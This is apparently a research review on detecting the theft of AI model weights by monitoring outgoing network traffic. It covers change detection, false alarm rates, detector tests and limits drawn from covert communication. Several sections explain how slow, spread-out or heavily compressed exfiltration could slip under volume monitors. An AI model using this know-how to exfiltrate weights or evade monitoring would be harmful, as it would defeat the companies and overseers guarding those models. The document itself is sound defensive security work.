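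Residuals are also correlated, because whatever makes one hour busy often lasts into the next, so a CUSUM adds up the same disturbance several times. According to *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022), correlation multiplies the variance of CUSUM statistics by about one plus twice the sum of the correlations between a value and all later ones. Suppose the correlation at the invented site is 0.5 between neighbouring hours and halves with each additional hour of separation. The sum is then 1 and the variance triples. Putting the larger sigma into Siegmund's formula cuts the time between false alarms from 86 days to roughly four. In simulations in *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024), a detector with no adjustment for correlation could end up alarming all the time.

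Raising the limit reduces false alarms, but it can also delay detection and miss real changes. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on three sets of about 800,000 measurements from network devices, after setting each detector's limit to give the same low false alarm rate. One detector assumed independent data and so needed a much higher limit. In the first dataset, it found 889 changes, while a detector that modelled the correlation found 4,030. On changes that both found, the detector that assumed independence took 29 measurements on average and the other took two. The true changes were not labelled, so some of the extra detections may be false, but that doesn't easily explain the difference in speed.

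Modelling the correlation means subtracting the part of each residual that the previous ones predict, which also subtracts part of a steady leak. With the halving pattern above, a 2.5 GB leak appears in full in its first hour and as 1.25 GB in every hour after that, while the noise only falls from 5 GB to 4.3 GB. Any rule then needs about three times as long to catch the leak as it would with independent residuals. The model also needs plenty of training data from quiet periods. In Fan and colleagues' simulations with strong correlation and a short training period, the detector that modelled the correlation did worse than the one that ignored it.

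### Estimating sigma and setting the limit

All three rules divide by sigma, so an error in sigma affects all of them. The ordinary standard deviation is sensitive to outliers because it squares every residual. Suppose one week of hourly residuals at the invented site includes a single legitimate copy of 200 GB. The standard deviation for that week rises from 5 GB to 16 GB, and the 4-sigma limit rises from 20 GB to 65 GB.

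A moving estimate has the same weakness. Münz and Carle updated theirs after every bin, weighting the newest squared residual by 0.01 and the old estimate by 0.99. At the invented site, the same 200 GB copy would raise the 4-sigma limit to about 82 GB, and the limit would take two weeks to drop below 25 GB again. Pausing updates after an alarm prevents this only if the spike triggers one.

Robust estimates ignore the size of extreme values. A common one is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the residuals from their own median, multiplied by 1.48 to match sigma for Gaussian data. One copy in a week of data hardly changes it, whether the copy is 200 GB or 2,000 GB.

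A robust sigma measures the spread of the middle of the distribution, but false alarms come from the tail. If traffic has a long tail, a limit of 4 robust sigmas will cause far more false alarms than it would under a Gaussian distribution. The team could instead set the limit directly from past residuals, but five weeks of hourly data contain only 840 values. That is enough to estimate how large a residual occurs once in a few hundred hours, but it gives very little information about those that occur once in 30,000. Any limit meant to give a false alarm only every few years therefore depends on an assumption about the shape of the tail.

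Fan and colleagues set their limits by simulation. They fitted a model to a quiet period, generated many artificial quiet series from it, ran the detector on each and recorded the highest value it reached. The limit is the value that only a chosen share of these highest values, such as 5%, exceeds. They also re-estimated the model from a short stretch of each artificial series, so the limit allows for errors in the estimates. A limit that rises slowly over time can go further and cap the chance of ever giving a false alarm, which is useful for checking model answers. Münz and Carle tried different values and settled on limits of 6, 8 and 10 sigma for different kinds of traffic.

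### Thousands of series and few thefts

One false alarm every 3.6 years is the rate for a single series. With 50 servers, the rate is one every 26 days. A company that watches 10,000 servers and destinations every hour would get between seven and eight a day, even with perfectly Gaussian residuals. If each series had the long tail of the log-normal server above, the same threshold would produce more than 700 a day.

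The share of alarms that point to a real theft depends on how common theft is:

```
real share = (thefts × detection rate) / (thefts × detection rate + false alarms)
```

Suppose a thief sends an extra 25 GB in an hour from the invented site once every two years, which is a pessimistic guess. The 4-sigma threshold catches 84% of these thefts, or 0.42 a year, and gives 0.28 false alarms a year, so about 60% of its alarms are thefts. If a legitimate transfer missing from the forecast also sets off the alarm once a month, that share drops to about 3%. Monitoring 10,000 series at the same threshold, still with one theft every two years, gives about 5,500 false alarms for each theft, even if the detector catches every theft.

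The result surprises people because the detector is so accurate on each individual test. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the standard analysis in computer security of this mistake, which statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. It shows that the share of alarms that are real depends much more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. Its example is a small installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, 66% of alarms are real if the detector catches every intrusion, and 58% are real if it catches only 70% of them. But if the false alarm rate is one in 1,000, the installation gets 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are real.

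He also looked for evidence on how many false alarms people will put up with. He found no experiments in computer security, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations and paper mills and on ships. These suggested that most operators no longer trust an alarm by the time half of its signals are false.

Axelsson noted that his model suits anomaly detection less well because it assumes that an intrusion affects only one event. This objection is fair for traffic volumes, since a leak that lasts for days gives an hourly detector dozens of chances to catch it, and CUSUM adds up the deviations from each hour. But this doesn't solve the threshold problem for a theft that finishes within an hour, because the detector has only one chance to catch it.

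Statisticians who run many tests at once often aim to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, adapted this to a continuous stream of measurements. Existing methods make the alarm threshold stricter as tests accumulate and relax it after each alarm. When anomalies are very rare, the threshold eventually becomes so strict that nothing can set off an alarm, so a company that went a year without one would have a detector that no longer worked. Rebjock and colleagues solved this by gradually discounting old tests, but the guarantee then covers mostly recent alarms.

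For detecting theft, the method's more important limitation is that it controls only the share of alarms caused by ordinary random variation. An unscheduled backup counts as a genuine anomaly, so a detector could meet a target of 10% false discoveries even if none of its alarms involved theft.

### Combining and sorting alarms

No limit on volume can solve the base-rate problem alone, so a security team needs other evidence. Suppose that 90% of thefts go to a destination the company has never used, but only 1% of false alarms do. A new destination then multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by 90, from 1 to 5,500 to about 1 to 60. If 90% of thefts also lack an approved transfer request, compared with 5% of false alarms, the odds improve another 18 times, to roughly 1 to 3. These percentages are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the two clues are independent among thefts and among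 false alarms, which they may not be. Still, two simple checks can improve the odds more than any realistic change to the threshold.

A team can also improve its alarms by choosing what to measure. When Münz and Carle counted connections instead of bytes on the port that Windows uses for file sharing, every alarm came from scanning, in which one machine tries to connect to many others in search of a way in. Connection counts would miss data stolen over a single connection, so they can supplement byte counts but not replace them.

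One transfer can also set off separate alarms for the server, the destination and the whole site. Software should group alarms that overlap in time and involve the same machines, so that a person opens one case. Otherwise duplicate alarms from the busiest transfers, usually backups, fill the queue.

Teams can also wait for confirmation. Acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring signals makes the system useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from this dilemma, as Axelsson does, and analyses waiting-time policies as a response. A simple version for the invented site is to raise an alarm only when traffic is more than 3 sigma above the forecast for two consecutive hours. With independent Gaussian residuals, this would happen by chance about once in 60 years. The rule would catch 95% of thefts that send an extra 25 GB an hour for two hours, but almost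 none that take one hour. Correlated residuals would also make false alarms much more frequent, because a high hour makes the next one more likely to be high.

A sensible approach is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Software can immediately cut off a very large transfer to an unapproved destination, since all the data could be gone before an analyst responds. A slow CUSUM alarm can wait in the queue until the next morning, because a leak that took 37 hours to detect will not do much more harm in another ten hours.

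Erbacher et al. (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argue that researchers should study false positives as closely as successful detections. The same applies to a company's own false alarms. If an analyst records the cause of each one, the team can add the recurring causes to the forecast's list of expected events.

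## How well do these detectors find data theft in tests?

A test of a theft detector should measure how many thefts it catches and how many false alarms it raises. Counting the thefts caught requires traffic known to contain thefts, but companies that suffer one rarely publish their flow records. Researchers have instead run detectors on ordinary traffic and investigated the alarms, or added simulated thefts to that traffic.

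### Ordinary traffic

Münz and Carle investigated the alarms in their 2006 traffic from a regional internet provider. The file transfers that set off all three of their charts were mostly a few hundred megabytes each, so byte counts could reveal a single large download in that traffic, but not whether it was legitimate.

The alarms that mattered most to the operator came largely from other measurements. Connection counts revealed one computer making many short remote logins to different servers, possibly to guess passwords. Counts of router error messages led to a computer that had spent five days trying to reach other machines on ports that worms often attack. It was very probably infected, but the rise in error messages passed the alarm limit only after the researchers lowered it from 8 sigma to 5. They investigated only the traffic that raised alarms, so nobody knows how many attacks the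 detector missed.

Greis and colleagues measured the accuracy of forecasts, not alarms. On hourly data, the Kalman filter was off by 11% to 15% on three of their four datasets and by 21% to 23% on email. SARIMA took several hours to fit a weekly cycle to hourly data, so they merged the data into four-hour blocks. SARIMA then did best on two of the datasets, but its error on email, with five weeks of history, was 2,100%. Changing one setting cut that error to 17%, and changing a different one raised it to 10,000%. A system that retrains automatically needs to check for errors this large, because they make its alarms useless.

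In live use, the same forecasting methods helped POST Luxembourg find call fraud, a misconfigured name server and a spam campaign. The researchers report no data thefts, and they do not say how many alarms staff examined to find these incidents. The fraud and the spam produced huge numbers of events, which a theft over a single connection would not.

### Why 99% accuracy can mean very little

Polverino (2022), in *NetFlow Based Anomalies Detector Using Prophet Forecasting Model*, reports an accuracy of 0.99. This master's thesis applied Prophet to flow records from a company's data centre. For each of six services, the software forecast the number of connections every five minutes and raised an alarm when the real number was more than 3.5 typical forecast errors above or below the forecast. Accuracy is the share of intervals that the detector classified correctly:

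```
accuracy = (true alarms + intervals correctly left alone) / all intervals
         = (15 + 23,918) / 24,192
         = 98.9%
```

The detector raised 274 alarms in two weeks, and 259 of them (about 95%) were false. The other 15 came from a faulty software deployment and some configuration changes, and the company recorded no attacks in that time. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been 99.94% accurate, because it would have been wrong in only 15 intervals.

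Accuracy is even less informative for theft, because theft is so rare. If one theft lasts an hour in a year of five-minute intervals, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate. The share of thefts caught and the number of false alarms a day are much more useful. Polverino's detector produced 18 or 19 false alarms a day from six services. One service with very spiky traffic caused 229 of the 259 false alarms, so a different method for that service might have removed most of them.

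The thesis lists no missed anomalies, but it relied on the company's incident records to decide which traffic was normal, so it would have treated an unnoticed theft as normal. It also counted connections and not the amount of data, which Polverino suggests trying in future work.

### Simulated thefts in real traffic

Powell (2019), in *Malicious Overtones*, argues that many anomaly detectors look for bursts that stand out from the surrounding traffic, so they can miss a thief who sends data gradually over days or weeks to an ordinary-looking destination. Powell built a detector that also looks at timing.

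The detector trains separately on two weeks of flow records from each machine. It groups all traffic between that machine and one remote address on one port into a "communication". A Fourier transform breaks each communication's traffic into regular cycles. A program that sends data every ten minutes produces a strong ten-minute cycle, even if the amounts are ordinary. One model learns the normal balance of incoming and outgoing bytes, and others learn the normal cycles and how activity is spread over the two weeks. All the models train only on normal traffic, so the detector does not need examples of theft.

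Powell tested it on 8,000 simulated thefts. The simplest sent nearly equal amounts of data at regular intervals, and the most general varied both the amounts and the timing. The table shows what share of the thefts missed by the byte-balance model were caught by the timing models. Powell set the detector to flag 2% of normal communications, and the last column shows the resulting number of false alarms per day.

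| Machine | Communications in two weeks | Simplest thefts caught | Most general thefts caught | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation | 4,143 | 85% | 82% | 6 |
| Email gateway | 23,036 | 75% | 45% | 33 |
| Public web server | 24,964 | 52% | 16% | 36 |

A workstation mostly receives data, so a steady outward flow is unusual. A web server normally sends data to unfamiliar addresses, often at regular intervals, so theft looks much like its ordinary traffic. Even the false alarm rate for workstations would be hard to manage in a company with thousands of them.

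Powell's full detector missed 6% of all simulated thefts of the most general kind on the workstation. An earlier method that looked only at bytes in and out missed 37%. Another earlier method, which looks for machines that send unusually large amounts of data, missed 97%, although its developers had found that it always detected thefts of more than 500 MB a day.

The 97% figure reflects the simulated thefts more than the method. Powell drew the size of each transfer from a range of 1 KB to 4 MB and the interval between transfers from a range of one second to one day. The median theft of the simplest kind therefore sent only about 19 MB a day. At that rate, sending a three-terabyte model would take more than 400 years. These tests are useful evidence about the theft of documents or code, but very weak evidence about the theft of weights.

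The percentages also depend on the mix of thefts Powell chose. Powell based the ranges on real transfers made with common tools on the same machines, but adding more thefts with extreme volumes would raise the share caught without improving the detector. Powell therefore reports the timing models' results only on thefts that the byte-balance model missed.

For the web server, detection worked better at an earlier stage of the theft, when a thief often has to copy files from elsewhere in the company to the machine that will send them out. Powell made five test copies to the server, from 25 MB to 1.5 GB, and all of them stood out clearly from two weeks of normal internal traffic. The model could detect them even with a threshold so high that no normal communication triggered an alert. Five copies to one server is a small test, but it supports measuring traffic between a company's storage and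 its outward-facing servers as well as at the network's outer edge.

In *Network Anomaly Detection Using Exponential Random Graph Models and Autoregressive Moving Average*, Tsikerdekis, Waldron and Emanuelson (2021) also combined real traffic with simulated thefts. The traffic came from a small public or non-profit organisation, and the thefts hid data in DNS queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses and most firewalls allow. Their detector forecasts which machines communicate with each other, not just how much they send. They designed it for small and medium-sized networks whose traffic patterns seldom change, which rules out most of a fast-growing AI company's network. They also note that similar earlier detectors could be roughly 90% accurate and still have a false positive rate of 50%.

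Newer research reports similar figures. *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) tested software on traffic from I2P, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. The software recognised I2P traffic almost perfectly from its metadata, then separated theft from legitimate use with 91.1% accuracy and caught 92.9% of the thefts. If half the test samples were thefts, about 11% of the legitimate samples caused false alarms. A company has little reason to allow I2P on servers that hold model weights, so recognising and blocking this traffic is probably more useful than trying to identify which of it is theft.

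### Public datasets

Independent researchers need public traffic data to check results like these, but little is available. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* (Koumar, Hynek and colleagues, 2026) provides 995 days of traffic, up to June 2026, from the Czech academic network that Liu and colleagues also used. The researchers highlight two events that a good detector should flag, though neither is an attack: a change to the Wi-Fi system that permanently raised the number of active addresses, and a measurement fault in 2024 that cut the recorded traffic to about 43% of normal for two weeks.

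The fault cut traffic by more than half, but byte volume deviated by only about 3 sigma, even against a baseline built from other years. A 4-sigma limit would probably have missed it. The network carries about 17 TB on a teaching weekday, so one sigma is probably around 3 TB, as much as the whole model in the earlier examples.

The same data show why reliable labels are hard to get. In one small part of the network, a single address raised the number of connections about tenfold between April and July 2023 and then disappeared. The data are anonymous, so an outsider cannot tell whether this was a research project, a faulty program or an attack. Researchers who label it normal may train a detector to ignore attacks, and those who label it an attack may penalise a detector that was right to ignore it.

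Long tests also reveal problems that short tests miss. The tests by Greis and colleagues, Polverino, and Münz and Carle lasted between one and seven weeks. Koumar and colleagues trained a seasonal model on one year of traffic and left it unchanged for the next 20 months. Its median error rose from 25.5% to 123.9%, out of a maximum of 200%. When they retrained the same kind of model every 30 days, its error stayed near 29.5%. They suggest retraining every two to three months, although this also gives an insider more opportunities to influence the baseline.

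Powell found much less change. The detector's false alarm rate stayed at about 2.5% on three later samples from the same workstation, taken a month apart. This result comes from only one machine, but it suggests that the right retraining schedule depends on the machine.

### General anomaly benchmarks

Researchers also compare anomaly detectors on time series from other fields, such as spacecraft and industrial equipment data. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) describes one such comparison of 44 methods and notes that surveys of the field agree that no single detector works best everywhere.

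Some widely used collections of test data are unreliable. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) lists flaws including wrong labels, anomalies that are trivial to find and unrealistic numbers of anomalies. *PaAno* (2026) reports that some labelled anomalies are indistinguishable from normal data. Wu and Keogh argue that one line of code can find the anomalies in many of these time series, according to *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025).

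A scoring method called point adjustment can also inflate test results. Under this method, a detector that flags any moment of a labelled anomaly is counted as having flagged all of it. Suppose a theft lasts 100 hours out of 1,000, and a detector raises alarms at random in 5% of hours. It will flag about five hours of the theft and 45 normal hours. The usual score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and balances the share of anomalous hours caught against the share of alarms that are real. Without point adjustment, the random detector's F1 is about 0.07. With it, the detector gets credit for all 100 hours, and its F1 rises to about 0.8.

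Point adjustment is partly reasonable, because a security team needs only one alarm to discover a theft. But it wrongly counts that one discovery as 100 successes while counting each false alarm once. Counting thefts caught and false alarms per day avoids this problem.

Stricter scores can still fail to measure the false alarms a company would face. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations of Time Series Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection* (2025) warns that common measures mislead when anomalies are rare. It uses 250 time series, each with one anomaly, and checks whether the detector's highest score falls on that anomaly. A company doesn't know whether last month's traffic contained a theft, and this test doesn't show how often the detector would raise an alarm in a month without one.

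*Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) reports that simple methods consistently beat more elaborate ones in recent comparisons that used the least problematic data and corrected the scoring. The data do not come from thefts, but the result is a good reason for a company to try simple forecasts before buying a complex system.

### Would the results carry over to an AI company?

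None of these tests used an AI company's traffic, and there appears to be no public test that did. Researchers have long asked whether results carry over from one network to another. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the computer security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why companies rarely used machine-learning anomaly detectors despite years of research. Their reasons included how much network traffic varies, the serious consequences of errors, and the difficulty of turning a report of unusual traffic into something an operator can act on.

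The Czech data show how much networks can differ. During the summer break, about a third of the institutions sent less than half their term-time traffic, while another third sent at least as much as usual. Only about one in six sent between 50% and 90%, the range the network's overall average would suggest for a typical institution. Teaching faculties and dormitories follow the academic calendar, but research clusters and hosting services do not. A detector that does well on a university's traffic may therefore do much better or much worse on a computing cluster.

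Inference clusters are probably easier to monitor than offices. Office staff use many programs and may start using a new online service on any day. An inference server does one job, and the company already counts the tokens it produces to bill customers. The company can use that count to estimate how many bytes should leave, without relying on the time of day. If the request logs at the invented site account for 118 GB in an hour and 120 GB leave, only 2 GB are unexplained. If the estimate is usually accurate to within 1%, sigma falls from 5 GB to about 1 GB.

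*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) also says that inference workloads differ significantly from standard networks. Its attack model assumes that the company limits the server's bandwidth to what customers are expected to need and checks that all outgoing traffic has an expected format. The paper assumes these conditions, which are reasonable for a well-run cluster, rather than measuring them.

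Powell's web server was the tested machine most similar to an inference server, and it had the worst results. Its traffic was regular, but that regularity made some thefts harder to distinguish from normal use. The detector also had no record of what customers had requested, so it could not identify which bytes the server had a reason to send. Predictable traffic is therefore most useful when the company can compare it with a record that the server cannot change. This approach is less useful for research clusters, where engineers start new jobs and copy large files at irregular times. Comparing total bytes also cannot catch data hidden inside legitimate answers, which requires a different kind of test.

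Without a test on the right kind of network, estimates of the risk depend on guesses. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance p of detecting the thief each day, so the chance that a theft lasting T days succeeds is:

```
chance of success = (1 − p)^T
```

A theft that takes 30 days succeeds 74% of the time if the daily chance of detection is 1%, and 4% of the time if it is 10%. No published test shows which daily chance is closer to the truth for an AI company.

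A company could estimate its own detection rate by sending model-sized files of random data to an address it controls, without warning the analysts on duty. It would need many trials at different speeds. Even if 20 day-long trials all went undetected, the true chance of detection could still be as high as 14% a day, at the 95% confidence level.

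## Would the theft of model weights show up against the forecast?

A thief who copied a 2 TB model out of the invented site over a day or a month would usually set off an alarm after taking about 4% of the file. A thief who spread the copying over a year would probably go unnoticed, mostly because no forecast is accurate enough over that long a period. Both conclusions assume that the theft adds to normal traffic and that the forecast adapts too slowly to treat the extra traffic as normal.

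### Three speeds of theft

Rinberg and colleagues classify a theft as fast if it finishes before people can intervene, intermediate if it takes days or weeks, and slow if it takes months or years.

The table shows how a 2 TB theft would look at the invented site, which normally sends 100 GB an hour with a sigma of 5 GB. The alarm rules are the 4-sigma threshold and the CUSUM with a limit of 10.

| Time taken | Extra traffic per hour | 4-sigma threshold | CUSUM |
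|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 83 GB (17 sigma) | Alarm in the first hour | Alarm in the first hour |
| 30 days | 2.8 GB (0.56 sigma) | 19% chance of an alarm during the month | Alarm after about 31 hours |
| 1 year | 0.23 GB (0.05 sigma) | 29% chance during the year, against 24% with no theft | Alarm about every 45 days, against 86 with no theft |

During the 30-day theft, traffic passes the threshold only if random variation adds another 3.4 sigma, which happens in about three hours out of 10,000. The CUSUM does much better because it adds up the small excesses, and by its average alarm time the thief has 87 GB. If the residuals were correlated as in the earlier example, a CUSUM retuned to give the same false alarm rate would be slower, taking about three days to raise an alarm, and the thief would have a tenth of the file by then.

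Spies often stay in a network for longer than a month. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the median intruder in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, but the median in espionage cases was 122 days. If a thief spread the 2 TB evenly over 122 days, the CUSUM would raise an alarm about every 15 days, or eight times in a period when one or two false alarms are normal. A team that investigated each alarm separately might dismiss all eight, but counting them would show that something was wrong.

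Counting alarms works less well for the year-long theft, which raises the expected number from four to eight. About one in 16 years without a theft produces eight or more by chance. An analyst investigating any one of these alarms would be searching for an extra 0.23 GB among 100 GB of ordinary traffic.

### When the theft is faster than the response

The one-day theft is easy to detect, so the loss depends on how quickly someone acts. The thief has 8% of the file if an analyst cuts the connection an hour after the first alarm, and 38% if no one responds until the morning shift, eight hours after it.

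A connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry the whole file in 27 minutes. An hourly detector would record a jump of 400 sigma, but usually after the transfer had finished. With five-minute bins, up to 19% of the file would be gone before the alarm, plus another 9% if the router reported its traffic two and a half minutes late. Software that cut the connection at that point would still keep most of the file from being stolen. Stopping a theft partway would help a great deal if, as Brown and colleagues assume, part of a model is far less valuable than all of it.

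Detecting the break-in may not give much earlier warning. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* covers more than 750 incidents that the security company investigated. In the fastest, attackers went from first access to taking data in 72 minutes, four times faster than the year before. The victims came from every major industry, and an AI company's weights should be harder to reach than most firms' files. Even so, a process that needs an hour of human attention at each step is too slow to stop an attacker that fast.

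### How much can random variation hide?

A slow theft is hard to see in any one hour, but its total keeps growing. Random variation grows more slowly, because high hours partly cancel low ones. Over T independent hours, the site's total varies by 5 × √T gigabytes:

```
excess in sigma = 2,000 / (5 × √T)

1 day:     2,000 / 24.5  =  82
30 days:   2,000 / 134   =  15
1 year:    2,000 / 468   =  4.3
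```

Even the year-long theft would therefore raise the year's total traffic by 4.3 sigma. A check that raised an alarm when a year's total was 3 sigma too high would catch it about 90% of the time and give a false alarm only once in 740 years. These rates assume the team knows exactly how much traffic the site would have sent without the theft.

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved a general version of this limit for radio. A sender transmits to a receiver while a warden listens and tries to detect the signal in background noise. The signal counts as hidden if the warden's probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss add up to nearly 1, which means the warden does little better than guessing. Under their theorem, known as the square-root law, the amount of information the sender can hide grows only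 with the square root of the number of transmissions. A sender who tries to hide more will, in the long run, either be detected or send a message the receiver can't decode reliably.

If the thief halves the hourly leak, the defender gets a quarter as much evidence each hour, but the theft takes twice as long, so the total evidence falls by half. A theft twice as large must therefore take four times as long to keep the total evidence the same.

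Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2019), in *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion*, found the same law for extra packets in a network stream. The warden in their proof only has to count packets and check whether the total exceeds the expected number by more than a set margin. Their simplest model assumes that packets arrive independently at a known average rate. If the invented site's traffic fit that model, with packets of 1,500 bytes, its hourly total would have a sigma of only 12 MB. The assumed sigma of 5 GB is about 400 times larger because real traffic comes in bursts, which let a thief hide far more data.

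A better forecast removes some of that cover. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026), the warden subtracts everything predictable before testing for a signal, so how much a sender can hide depends on the variance of what remains. At the invented site, comparing traffic with the request logs might cut sigma from 5 GB to 1 GB, and the year-long theft would then be 21 sigma above the noise instead of 4.3.

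The team also has to keep its records long enough to detect the leak, which takes about six months to reach 3 sigma. By then half of the file has gone. Kutscher warns that companies commonly delete logs after 90 days, which leaves them unable to see long intrusions, some of which last nearly 400 days. Ninety days of the year-long theft amount to 2.1 sigma, which is weak evidence. Keeping every flow record for years may be expensive, but a year of hourly totals is only 8,760 numbers per meter.

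### Why forecast error matters more than noise

The year-long theft adds 0.23 GB an hour to traffic of 100 GB an hour. If the forecast is too high by a quarter of one percent, or 0.25 GB an hour, total traffic stays below the forecast even with the theft. Over a year, that error adds up to 2.2 TB, which is more than the size of the whole model.

This kind of error doesn't shrink as the team collects more hours of traffic data, so the amount that could leak unnoticed grows in proportion to time, not to its square root. The table compares that amount with the 3-sigma margin a team needs for random variation.

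| Period | 3-sigma margin for noise | Hidden by a forecast 0.25% too high | Hidden by a forecast 1% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 73 GB | 6 GB | 24 GB |
| 30 days | 402 GB | 180 GB | 720 GB |
| 1 year | 1,404 GB | 2,190 GB | 8,760 GB |

Noise is the main problem in detecting thefts that last a few days, but for those that last a year, even a tiny forecast error matters more than noise. A 1% error starts to matter more after little more than a week. The team usually doesn't know the size or direction of the error, so it has to leave a margin for it or face constant false alarms when the forecast is too low.

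Some error is unavoidable because the team must estimate normal traffic from a limited history. With five weeks of hourly data, it can estimate the invented site's average only to within about 0.17 GB an hour, even if nothing about the site changes. With that uncertainty included, the year-long theft stands out by 1.3 sigma instead of 4.3. A full year of clean history raises that to 3 sigma, but only if the second year's traffic would have matched the first without the theft. That almost certainly wouldn't be true at an AI company that wins customers, releases new models and changes how it sends answers.

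*Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains that a sender can hide a steady flow of data, rather than an amount that grows only with the square root of time, if the noise fluctuates and the warden lacks "a constant baseline of noise for comparison". According to *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016), the steady rate falls towards zero as the sender insists on a smaller chance of detection. The warden can restore the square-root limit by measuring the noise during quiet periods, but *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that this fails if the noise has changed by the time the sender transmits.

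These results are about radio, but a security team faces the same difficulty. It can measure normal traffic accurately in March and still have a wrong forecast for September. Request logs help because they record how many more answers customers asked for in September. But the team must still estimate bytes per token, and an estimate 0.25% too high hides as much stolen data as a forecast 0.25% too high. Engineers can reduce that error by measuring bytes per token on a trusted test server after each software change. The team can also require a known cause for every lasting rise in traffic, however small.

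### Measuring each group of servers

A forecast error of 0.25% can hide less stolen data when the meter covers less traffic. Suppose the team splits the invented site's 50 servers into ten groups of five and measures each group separately. Each group sends 10 GB an hour, with a sigma of about 1.6 GB if the groups vary independently.

If the year-long theft comes from one group, its 0.23 GB an hour adds up to more than 13 sigma above that group's noise. A 0.25% error in the group's forecast is only 0.025 GB an hour, and the error would have to exceed 2% to match the leak. Load balancing makes groups harder to forecast than sites, but the percentage errors for groups would have to be about nine times as large as those for sites to cancel the benefit of monitoring groups separately.

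The team can also detect theft faster by running ten CUSUMs, with their limits raised so that together they give no more false alarms than the single one did. The ten CUSUMs would catch the 30-day theft after about six hours instead of 31, when less than 1% of the file had been stolen.

Metering each server separately works poorly when a thief uses many servers at once. In Rinberg and colleagues' example of a fast theft, 10,000 compromised servers each send one ten-thousandth of the weights, which is 200 MB per server for a 2 TB model. If each server behaved like those at the invented site and the theft took an hour, the extra traffic would be only 0.3 sigma on any one server but 28 sigma in the combined total.

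Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, measured this trade-off in simulations of 100 data streams. They shifted the average of some streams by one standard deviation and counted how many observations each rule needed to detect the shift. They set all the rules to give a false alarm about once in 5,000 observations.

| Rule | 1 stream shifted | 10 streams shifted | All 100 shifted |
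|---|---|---|---|
| Watch for the single most unusual stream | 25.5 | 12.6 | 7.2 |
| Add up the evidence from all streams | 82.0 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| Add up the evidence, assuming a tenth of streams have shifted | 31.6 | 6.7 | 2.0 |

The last rule gives little weight to streams that look normal, so it performs well in all three cases. Tartakovsky (2023), in *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models*, likewise writes that running a separate CUSUM on each stream is simple but works poorly when many streams change. A company that doesn't want to build a combined rule can run meters for each server, each group and the whole site, and accept a few more false alarms.

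### How far can a thief compress the weights?

All these figures assume that the thief sends the full 2 TB. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, often to a half or a quarter of their original size. A thief could compress the weights further because, unlike a model serving customers, the stolen copy doesn't have to work immediately and can be repaired later.

Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller the file can get under that looser condition. Their method replaces small groups of weights with the nearest entries in a short table, then stores the remaining errors in the same way. They then train the compressed model to recover its abilities. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, to 1.15 bits per parameter and trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of what its developers had used. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of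 general knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%.

The paper calls this 16-fold compression with minimal loss, but going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The model's ability to predict web text also declined more than its test score did, with the average error rising from 3.28 to 3.69. A model with 7 billion parameters did worse, with its MMLU score falling from 70.5% to 65.5% at about fivefold compression and to 48.5% at about tenfold. However, the researchers repaired it with only a twentieth as much training, so the two models are hard to compare.

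The evidence for higher ratios is weaker. In an earlier workshop abstract, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika claimed up to 16-fold compression, while the 2026 paper's abstract gives a range of 16 to 100. The 2026 paper also suggests that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 could shrink 160-fold, because larger models seemed easier to compress. That figure is based on how closely the restored weights matched the originals. The researchers did not repair the compressed Llama model or run full tests on it, so how well it would work is unknown.

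How much compression shrinks the weights also depends on their starting format. If a 2 TB file already stores one byte per parameter, compressing it to 1.15 bits per parameter makes it only seven times smaller, or about 290 GB.

### What compression does to the defender's margin

At 16-fold compression, the 2 TB model becomes a 125 GB file, about as much as the invented site sends in 75 minutes. Spread over 30 days, it adds 0.17 GB an hour and ends less than one sigma above the noise, compared with 15 sigma for the full file. By the square-root law, a file 16 times smaller can be sent undetected in 1/256 of the time. The next table gives the longest theft that would still reach 3 sigma by the time it finished, if the baseline were perfect.

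| Meter | Sigma per hour | 2 TB file | 125 GB file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site | 5 GB | 2 years | 3 days |
| One group of five servers | 1.6 GB | 20 years | 29 days |
| Whole site, compared with request logs | 1 GB | 51 years | 72 days |

Forecast errors make the longer periods unrealistic. On the whole-site meter, a forecast error of 0.25% would hide 125 GB in three weeks, however well the request logs reduced the noise. For the group of five servers, the same error rate would take about seven months to hide as much, so measuring smaller groups protects better against a compressed theft.

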